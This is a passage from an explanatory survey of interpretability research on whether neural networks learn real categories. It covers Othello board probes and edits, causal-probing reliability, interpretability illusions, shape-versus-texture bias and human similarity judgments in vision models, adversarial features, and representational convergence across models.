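They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles, not much better than the 26.7% or more on a network with random weights. A probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. A probe this powerful might have computed the board state itself, but on the random network it was still wrong on at least 25.4% of tiles, so most of the improvement came from what the network had learned in training.

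To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues made it play as if a disc had changed colour. If the probe classified tile E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the activation in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the probability the probe assigned to black. They did this at the fourth layer and every later one, because the later layers also use earlier activations that still reflect the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

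Without the edit, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when checked against the new board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. With the edit, the average was 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the edited boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second set is the harder test because the network can't have seen a game that led to such a board.

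*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the probing to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding doesn't depend on one network.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network using different labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and were correct on up to 99.6% of tiles. Linear probes for black and white were correct on at most about 75%.

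The choice of labels matters because the players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next, unless it flips. Suppose a direction gives "mine" a score of +1 and "yours" a score of −1. A black disc then scores +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Over a whole game, black and white discs both average about 0, so a linear probe can't use this direction to tell them apart. It can still distinguish empty tiles from occupied ones. Roughly half the tiles are empty over the course of a game, so a probe that identified those and chose colours at random for the rest would be right about three-quarters of the time, which is close to the accuracy Nanda and colleagues report. A nonlinear probe can do better by combining the score with information about whose turn it is.

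The new labels also made the edit much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the older method's 0.12. They also "erased" discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

So the category researchers found depended on the one they looked for. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The edits alone would not have exposed the problem, because both versions worked. In any single position it is clear whose turn it is, so changing a disc from white to black also changes it from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. Better evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. Some of them draw only on every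 other move, and so only on one player's moves.

The network probably has other ways to find legal moves besides its internal board. From about mid-game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few tiles are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Yet editing the board in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was using the board even though it might not have needed to.

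### Readable is not the same as used

In the Othello model, the directions that revealed the board also changed the moves. In larger models, a direction can do one without the other: it can reveal a category without changing the output, or change the output without revealing a category. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained on both images and text answer text-only questions differently because of the image training. In one task, the model reads a list of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the start. In a control task, it decides whether a logical expression is true. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average representation of images from the average representation of text, and removed the resulting direction while the model answered.

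In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at the sixth layer lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. The two effects differ by 33.2 points, and none of 101 random directions had an effect as large. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered navigation accuracy by just 2.0 points, so the effect seems to come from the training on images.

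BAGEL, another of the models, has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, and both feed the same language model. Probes could detect whether a route ended ahead of its start or behind it with 84.2% accuracy in Chameleon and 82.5% in BAGEL's understanding pathway, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing the text-minus-image direction of the understanding pathway had no reliable effect. It harmed logic slightly more than navigation, but the difference of −7.3 points was within the range of chance.

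| Model and pathway | Accuracy of probe for the route's end | Extra harm to navigation when the direction is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 84.2% | 33.2 points |
| BAGEL, understanding | 82.5% | −7.3 points (not reliable) |
| BAGEL, generation | – | 16.8 points |

The last row shows that BAGEL as a whole does depend on a direction of this kind, the one from the generation pathway. The result for the understanding pathway doesn't prove that the model never uses the spatial information there. Removing 16 directions from that pathway instead of one lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on control tasks. The spatial information may be so mixed up with more general abilities that no small set of directions isolates it.

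In two other models, probe accuracy seems an even worse guide to whether the model uses the information. In Emu3, a probe could read the end of the route with 90.4% accuracy, but the model answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the direction whose removal had the largest effect told the two kinds of question apart with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, because the two kinds of question use such different words.

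Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, but Chameleon scored 42% before the edit and 14% after it. Part of the drop may come from invalid or systematically wrong answers rather than from losing information about the route. In a separate run with a higher starting accuracy, the same removal lowered Chameleon's accuracy by only 13.2 points. The effect is probably real, given the comparison with random directions, but its size is uncertain.

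### When the edit does something else

An intervention is informative only if it changes the intended category and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well common methods do this in BERT. They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. The interventions were meant to change whether BERT represented the subject as singular or plural, without changing the same property for the nearby noun, "keys".

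After each edit, separate probes checked what the activation now contained. Completeness measures how close the probe's answer about the target comes to the intended one. If the edit should turn "singular" into "plural" and the probe gives plural a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should erase the property, the ideal answer is 50%, and a probability of 90% gives a completeness of only 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the probe's answer about the other noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and these are the results at BERT's last layer:

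| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the property (two methods) | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Changing it in small steps to satisfy a nonlinear probe (three methods) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Moving it to the opposite value with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |

If a removal is incomplete, the output may stay the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the category. If an edit damages other information, the output may change for that reason, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does use the category. In the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, the step-by-step edits did better than the method that was best at the last layer.

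The low scores for removal may be partly unfair. Every English noun is either singular or plural, so no real sentence produces an activation with grammatical number erased, and the probes used for checking were not trained on any. Canby and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer edits that replace one value with another.

A model can also compensate for an edit. McGrath and others (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another component. Something similar may happen in the Othello network. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only once the researchers repeated the edit at later layers. If they had stopped after one layer, they might have concluded that the network didn't use its representation of the board.

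### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can succeed by using a pathway that is normally inactive. In the three-entry network from the start of this section, the output is *2h₂ + h₃*, and *h₂* is 0 for every input. The inputs 1 and 3 give activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Copying *h₁* from the second run into the first gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying *h₂* changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. Copying along the direction halfway between the *h₁* and *h₂* axes, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for input 3.

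The network uses *h₃*, which stayed at 1 throughout the experiment. The experiment took the difference between the inputs from *h₁*, which has no effect on the output, and changed the output through *h₂*, which normally never changes. The result wrongly suggests that the network carries *x* along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence about Mary and John going to the store stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by passing on the position of the repeated name. If a researcher copies in that position from a sentence with the names in the other order, the model should start to prefer "John". The researchers searched for a direction that would do this in a part of layer 8 where earlier work had found no important role. Copying along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for "Mary",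 whereas copying the whole activation of that part strengthened the preference by 8%.

A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation containing it is suspicious. Makelov and colleagues therefore split the direction into a disconnected part, which cannot affect later layers, and a remainder that can. Copying along the remainder alone reduced the preference by only 13.5%, so most of the original effect had depended on the disconnected part. They ran the same test on a direction in the model's main stream of activations, where they expected to find the position signal. Copying along the full direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and copying without the disconnected part still reduced it by 127.5%.

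Researchers disagree about whether the first kind of result should be called an "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. If we rotate the coordinates of the three-entry network, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and other directions look disconnected or dormant. They answer that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a network's division into components should count as a fact about how it works.

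Researchers can still check whether an edit keeps the model's activations within the range seen on real inputs. In the small network, *h₂* is 0 for every real input, but the edit sets it to 1. In GPT-2, the edited layer also produced values outside its usual range. An edit that keeps every part of the activation close to values seen on real inputs is better evidence of normal use, although individually normal values can still form an abnormal combination.

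Random directions are another useful control, but they must match the real edit in size. Zhang and colleagues rescaled random directions so that each removed as much of Chameleon's activation as the real one did. Over the first eight layers, removing the real direction had a selective effect of 15.2 points, compared with an average of −1.9 for the random ones. The same control weakened another result. When they removed the direction at the sixth layer and added it back at the seventh, navigation accuracy recovered by 8.0 points. Adding random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, so most of the recovery depended little on which direction they added.

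### What each grade of evidence supports

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

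If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that is evidence that refusal is readable at that layer. It does not show that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit affects refusals under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompts.

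A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, such as whether a model that answered a harmful request would have refused if one activation had been different. This is easier to study in a network than in a patient in a drug trial, because we can run the same prompt again with that activation changed. It is still hard to decide what to hold fixed and which edit counts as changing only the concept in question. Even a clear result applies only to that prompt, unless the researcher also has a tested account of how the model works on others.

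Joshi and colleagues stress the difference between sufficient and necessary causes. If copying an activation from a run about the Eiffel Tower into a run about the Colosseum makes the model answer "Paris", the activation was sufficient to produce that answer. To test whether it is also necessary, the researcher has to disrupt it in the Eiffel Tower run and see whether the model still answers "Paris". The model may still do so even if the activation is sufficient, because backup pathways can produce the same answer.

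In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use only to mean that a probe works. Others argue that interpretability research should aim more at practical success and less at finding the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that a method can work on its test cases and fail elsewhere, and that knowing what the evidence has ruled out helps predict when it will fail.

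The Othello edits are unusually strong interventional evidence because the rules of the game determine the legal moves for any edited board. Researchers could check all of the network's predicted moves against those rules, even on boards that can't occur in play. No comparable rules specify how a model should answer after someone raises its "honesty" score by two units. Researchers can usually check only whether its answers become more honest on average, which could also happen if the edited direction mixes honesty with a formal tone.

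## Do vision models sort the world as people do?

Unlike Othello boards, photographs have no rules that determine how to categorize them correctly. Researchers mostly check a vision model's categories against people's by giving the model and people the same pictures and the same task. Some also compare models with one another, on the theory that a category is more likely to be real if several models learn it independently.

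### A cat with the skin of an elephant

An object's shape and surface texture usually go together, so a network that does well on ordinary photographs could be using either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which the two conflict. They used style transfer, which alters an image until its outlines match one picture and its fine local patterns match another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

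The test has 1,280 of these pictures, from 16 everyday categories. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on the category they had seen, with no hint about whether to go by shape or texture. The networks classified the same pictures. The score, known as shape bias, ignores every answer that fits neither cue:

*shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)*

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, chose it far less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four had correctly classified every original picture used in the mixtures, so they could recognise the cat and the elephant skin separately.

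The training pictures explain much of this. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, so small patches of texture are enough for most of the task. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture learned a different category when a different cue predicted the label, as with the pneumonia networks and their hospitals.

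### Higher scores and doubts about the test

Several newer models score much higher. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.60 for a large OpenCLIP model, which learned to match images with captions. Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, reached 0.99, compared with 0.96 for people. Some researchers took Imagen's result as a sign that learning to generate images makes a model's categories more like people's.

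Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail that carries texture. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur, with no change to its weights. The shape-bias score therefore depends on how pictures are preprocessed as well as on the categories the network has learned.

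Blurring is not just a trick, because the human eye and the early stages of human vision also filter out fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. It also made OpenCLIP's mistakes more like people's. The measure for this is error consistency:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here, a model and a person "agree" on a picture when both are right or both are wrong about it. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, *κ* is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Blurring raised OpenCLIP's *κ* from 0.28 to 0.37, past Imagen's 0.31.

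Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the cue-conflict test. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any label they knew, they named the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. Most of their answers named neither, and the score excludes those. People also found the textures hard to identify, and their agreement about them was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

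Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 pictures that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. A network earns 1 point if the right label is its first guess, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Its texture preference is its average score for texture divided by the sum of its averages for texture and shape. ResNet-50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The new test doesn't set the two cues against each other, so the lower score doesn't necessarily reverse the famous result. A network could recognise shapes and textures equally well on their own and still go by texture when they conflict.

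Even the background affects the shape-bias score. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object. This change raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised it in other networks.

As of 2026, whether a vision model relies more on shape or texture depends on the kind of model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image classifiers still rely mostly on texture, while those trained with help from language rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all six large pretrained models they tested, three from OpenCLIP and three from the DINOv2 family, which learned from images without labels. The old test had found a reliable preference in only one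 of the three OpenCLIP models. Results also differ widely between objects, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), so an average can hide the fact that a model uses shape for some categories and texture for others.

### Which of the three is the odd one out?

Cue-conflict pictures test one distinction that researchers chose in advance. Similarity judgments cover more. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs. A network can do the same task if researchers take its activation for each picture and calculate the similarity of each pair:

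*S_ij = h_i · h_j*

The pair with the highest similarity belongs together, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

A toy network might give each picture two numbers, one for "green and scaly or leafy" and one for "animal". A lizard gets (3, 1), a leaf (3, 0) and a dog (0, 2). The similarity, measured by dot product, is 9 for lizard and leaf, 2 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog, so the network picks the dog as the odd one out. Most people would probably pick the leaf. If we divide the first number by 3 and multiply the second by 3, the similarity of lizard and leaf falls to 1, that of lizard and dog rises to 18, and the network picks the leaf. A probe could read "animal" perfectly in both versions, so its accuracy doesn't reveal how much weight the distinction has, which the odd-one-out task does measure.

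People don't always agree on the answer, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. The standard pictures come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), researchers collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from the disagreements that no model could predict more than about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

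*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) examines what lies behind such choices. The researchers used 4.7 million human judgments on the THINGS objects and calculated 20 million choices for VGG-16 from 24,102 pictures of the same objects. Separately for people and the network, they then searched for a short list of non-negative numbers for each object, mostly zeros, whose products would predict the choices. This took 68 numbers, or dimensions, per object for people and 70 for the network.

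The overall match was moderate, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two tables of similarities for all pairs of objects. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one was about meaning, such as "food", or about appearance, such as "round" or "green". A clear majority of the dimensions from people were about meaning, while the network had a larger share than people did about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same bias toward appearance, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

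Dimensions that seemed to match also had different boundaries. People's "animal" dimension was high for animals in general, but its counterpart in VGG-16 was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. In many triplets, the network and people made the same choice using different dimensions, so they can behave alike even when their categories differ. VGG-16 dates from 2014, and the human dimensions come from choices about similarity, which may not involve the same processes as recognising an object.

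### Broad categories are the hardest

A further study, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that the mismatch depends on how broad the categories are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some mixed very different things, some stayed within one category, and some turned on the boundary between two categories. The researchers compared the models' choices with the majority choice:

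| Kind of triplet | Models before extra training | Models after extra training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The figure for people is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model can score higher because individuals have quirks that a majority vote cancels out.

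Before the extra training, the models were good at category boundaries, a task close to what many of them had learned. When comparing very different things, the weakest model, an image classifier called ViT-B, was barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

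For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of one large vision model's activations to the human judgments on THINGS, much like the rescaling in the lizard example. This "teacher" then produced a large set of humanlike judgments on ImageNet pictures, and the other models learned to reproduce them. Afterwards, lizards were close to other animals in the models' representations. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On triplets of very different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 after it.

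These models had learned to imitate people, so their scores don't show that ordinary training leads to human categories. But the extra training also helped with tasks that didn't involve similarity judgments. When the models learned new categories from one labelled example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. This suggests that the way people group things is more than a convention and captures something useful about the world.

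### Comparing mistakes with a human hierarchy

People also arrange their categories in levels, such as oak, tree and plant. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's uncertainty follows such a hierarchy. They take the probability the model gives to each class and sum these up the hierarchy, so the probability of "tree" is the total for all kinds of tree. They then calculate the entropy at each level, which is high when the model divides its probability among many options. The score is how much entropy falls from one level to the next one up.

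Here are three predictions that all give 60% to the first class and 20% to each of the other two:

| Classes | Entropy over classes | Entropy one level up | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, oak, willow (all trees) | 1.37 bits | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark (fish), whale and dolphin (aquatic mammals) | 1.37 bits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Elephant, mushroom, lamp (nothing in common) | 1.37 bits | 1.37 | 0 |

In the first case, the model divides nearly all its probability among tree species. The last case is a much worse confusion, although the top probability is 60% in all three.

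Boggust and colleagues applied this to ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes that belong to 20 broader groups. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the network's uncertainty disappeared when those classes were combined into the group "people". Across all pictures, the network was confident of a single class or a single broader group in nearly half of its decisions, but those decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from pictures on which it spread its confidence across at least four unrelated concepts.

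A low score can also result from how the hierarchy was built. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in each group, so it divides vehicles into two groups more or less arbitrarily. It also separates sharks from whales on biological grounds that are hard to see in a picture 32 pixels wide. A network that groups them together departs from zoology, but people might do the same with such blurry pictures. Because the method uses only the model's outputs, it doesn't show which internal states produce the confusion.

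### Real patterns that people cannot see

A vision model can sort images differently from people because it is faulty or because it has found something real that people can't perceive. Evidence for the second possibility comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

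A toy calculation shows how a pattern can be both predictive and invisible. A picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.01 higher in pictures of dogs and 0.01 lower in pictures of cats, and otherwise varies independently by about 0.2. Nobody could see this difference in a single pixel. But the total of all the numbers is about 31 above the midpoint for dogs and 31 below it for cats, with random variation of only about 11, so the total identifies the animal more than 99% of the time. Lowering every number by 0.02, which is far too little to notice, gives a picture of a dog the total of a typical cat picture.

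In the terms Ilyas and colleagues use, a feature *f* is useful if it correlates with the label *y* (+1 or −1) on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change *δ* that an adversary could make:

*useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0*

*robust: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0*

The total in the toy example is useful but not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They took each training picture, for example one of a dog, and chose another class at random, for example "cat". They altered the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". The resulting training set looks full of obvious mistakes to a person. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for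 a network trained on the original pictures and labels.

The new network must have learned something that is also present in real pictures of cats, and it can't have been anything people would call catlike, since the pictures it learned from didn't look like cats. A second version of the experiment rules out the possibility that the alterations added a trace of visible catlikeness. It changes the labels according to a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, get the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible features would then give real dogs that wrong label, but the new network still labeled 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly.

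Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results but limited its conclusion by finding that some adversarial images exploit no real pattern. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an image that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. An image that did had probably altered a pattern in the data that all five networks had learned, while one that didn't had probably exploited a blind spot in the original network. After a small random crop, rotation or change of colour, the network labelled about 86% of the blind-spot images correctly again, but it still mislabelled 95% of ordinary adversarial images. Blind-spot images were common when the alterations were very small, but as the alterations grew larger, most images exploited patterns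 in the data instead.

The invisible patterns may also not be very general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and concluded that they are more like shortcuts for one kind of training. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues therefore shows that a category can match a dataset and its labels without matching human perception. It does not show whether the pattern belongs to cats or only to the way people photograph and collect pictures of them.

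### When separately trained models agree

Crawford and colleagues used agreement between networks to distinguish a pattern in the data from an accident of training. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from agreement. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models' internal representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. They suggest this happens because all the models are approximating the same underlying reality.

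Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the activations may have different lengths and their entries have no common order. Instead, they compare how each model relates the same items to one another. In the main experiment, a vision model processes pictures and a language model processes their captions. Each picture-caption pair is one item. For each item, the researchers list its ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that appears on both lists. If a picture of a harbour and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

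A different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once. If *A_ij* is the similarity of items *i* and *j* in one model and *B_ij* is their similarity in the other, both adjusted so that the average activation is zero, then

*CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij²)*

A score of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern. Huh and colleagues reported that both kinds of score are higher for more capable models.

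Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of this rise is an artefact of model size. If each model assigns *d* random numbers to each of *n* items, CKA is roughly *d/(n + d)* even though the models have nothing in common. That is 0.5 when *d* equals *n*, and higher for wider models. Neighbour lists are affected much less, since the overlap expected by chance is *k/(n − 1)* for *k* neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 items. Deeper models also have more chances to get a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

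They correct for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They then count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling can produce. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned pictures. For CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in the score with model size. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So more capable language models match vision models better on which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they match on the distances.

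Researchers disagree about what this leaves of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* treats shared neighbours as a weaker form of convergence, which it calls Aristotelian. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. One compares which items are neighbours and the other compares how similar items are, so the contrast need not mean that models agree locally and disagree globally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the original theory predicts that distances between items match across models, while the measure that best supports it ignores distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models trained with different objectives had quite different similarity structures until the extra training on humanlike judgments made them more alike.

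Even if the agreement is real, it could come from something the models share other than the world. The models in these comparisons are all transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and most of their training data comes from the internet, where people chose what to photograph and how to describe it. Shuffling the captions controls for chance agreement but not for agreement that comes from these shared sources. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool networks with other architectures, which they attribute to the networks learning the same patterns that people can't see. Separate models can therefore agree on a category that no person would recognise. Landau and Keren note that such agreement is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

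### Conditions for a shared category

Agreement would be better evidence if we knew when different models have to share a category. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a result of this kind. They consider two models that make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions, given here for observations in two parts, *X₁* and *X₂*:

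- Once we know the variable, *X₁* tells us nothing more about *X₂*.
- We can work out the variable from *X₁* alone, and also from *X₂* alone.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and *X₁* and *X₂* are two runs of 1,000 tosses. Once we know which way the coin is bent, the first run doesn't help us predict the second. We can also infer the bend, almost certainly, from either run alone. The bend is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately, and the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions do.

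To prove this, suppose one model has a variable *M* that meets the first condition, and the other has a variable *Z* that meets the second. Then calculating *Z* from *X₁* or from *X₂* gives the same result. Once *M* is known, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent, so the two calculated values of *Z* are independent too. They can only be certain to agree if neither varies, so *M* must determine *Z*. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the two models have the same category under different names.

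The theorem doesn't show that any particular network contains such a variable, or that "cat" or "ripe" meets the conditions. The result also depends on how we divide the observations into parts. A natural latent may not be the category we wanted, either. In the Mount Sinai chest X-rays, images from the emergency department had inverted colours, which are visible in either half of an image. The inversion therefore meets the second condition, and any variable that fully accounts for what the two halves have in common has to include it. Two models that learned such a variable would agree about the scanner even if neither could recognise pneumonia.

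## Do models learn the real structure of places and physical systems?

Researchers know the true state of some systems. For example, a simulated planet has an exact position, velocity and mass at every moment, and a street map lists every junction. Researchers can therefore compare a model's internal states with the true state, instead of with labels or with other models, whose agreement is a poor substitute for knowing the truth.

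### What counts as a world model

People use "world model" for anything from good predictions to a full simulator inside a network. In their paper on the term, Li and colleagues give a precise definition, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Let *w* be the state of a living room. The robot's camera turns it into an input *α(w)*, and the first part of the network turns that into an activation *f₁(α(w))*. Let *φ(w)* be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if some function *g* satisfies, at least approximately,

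*g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)*

In other words, reading the position from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the room. Both *φ* and *g* must be simple, because a complicated *g* could compute the position by itself. In practice, *g* is usually a linear probe.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read the same description from the raw input, "emergent" if no such function can read it from the output, and "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. Accuracy is not one of the conditions. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves in a table, without having a model of the game.

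For a real living room, *φ* depends on how a person describes the scene. In a simulation, a few lines of code compute it exactly and, like the rules of Othello, also determine what should happen after an edit. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used this to test a network that predicted the motion of two colliding discs. Its training data included trajectories with altered velocities. They edited the network's 192-number hidden state once to change one disc's velocity, let it predict the next 12 steps without further input, and compared the result with the simulator's correct path. Edits confined to four directions in the hidden state were enough to make the predictions follow that path, but edits to a disc's position failed the controls for side effects.

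When researchers know a system's true state, they can also find that a model's category for it has an unexpected shape. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that predicts images of a car in a valley, in which the activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. Moving an activation along this curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image, but moving it in a straight line between two positions often produced a garbled image. A single direction would therefore describe the model's category for position poorly.

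### Maps and timelines in language models

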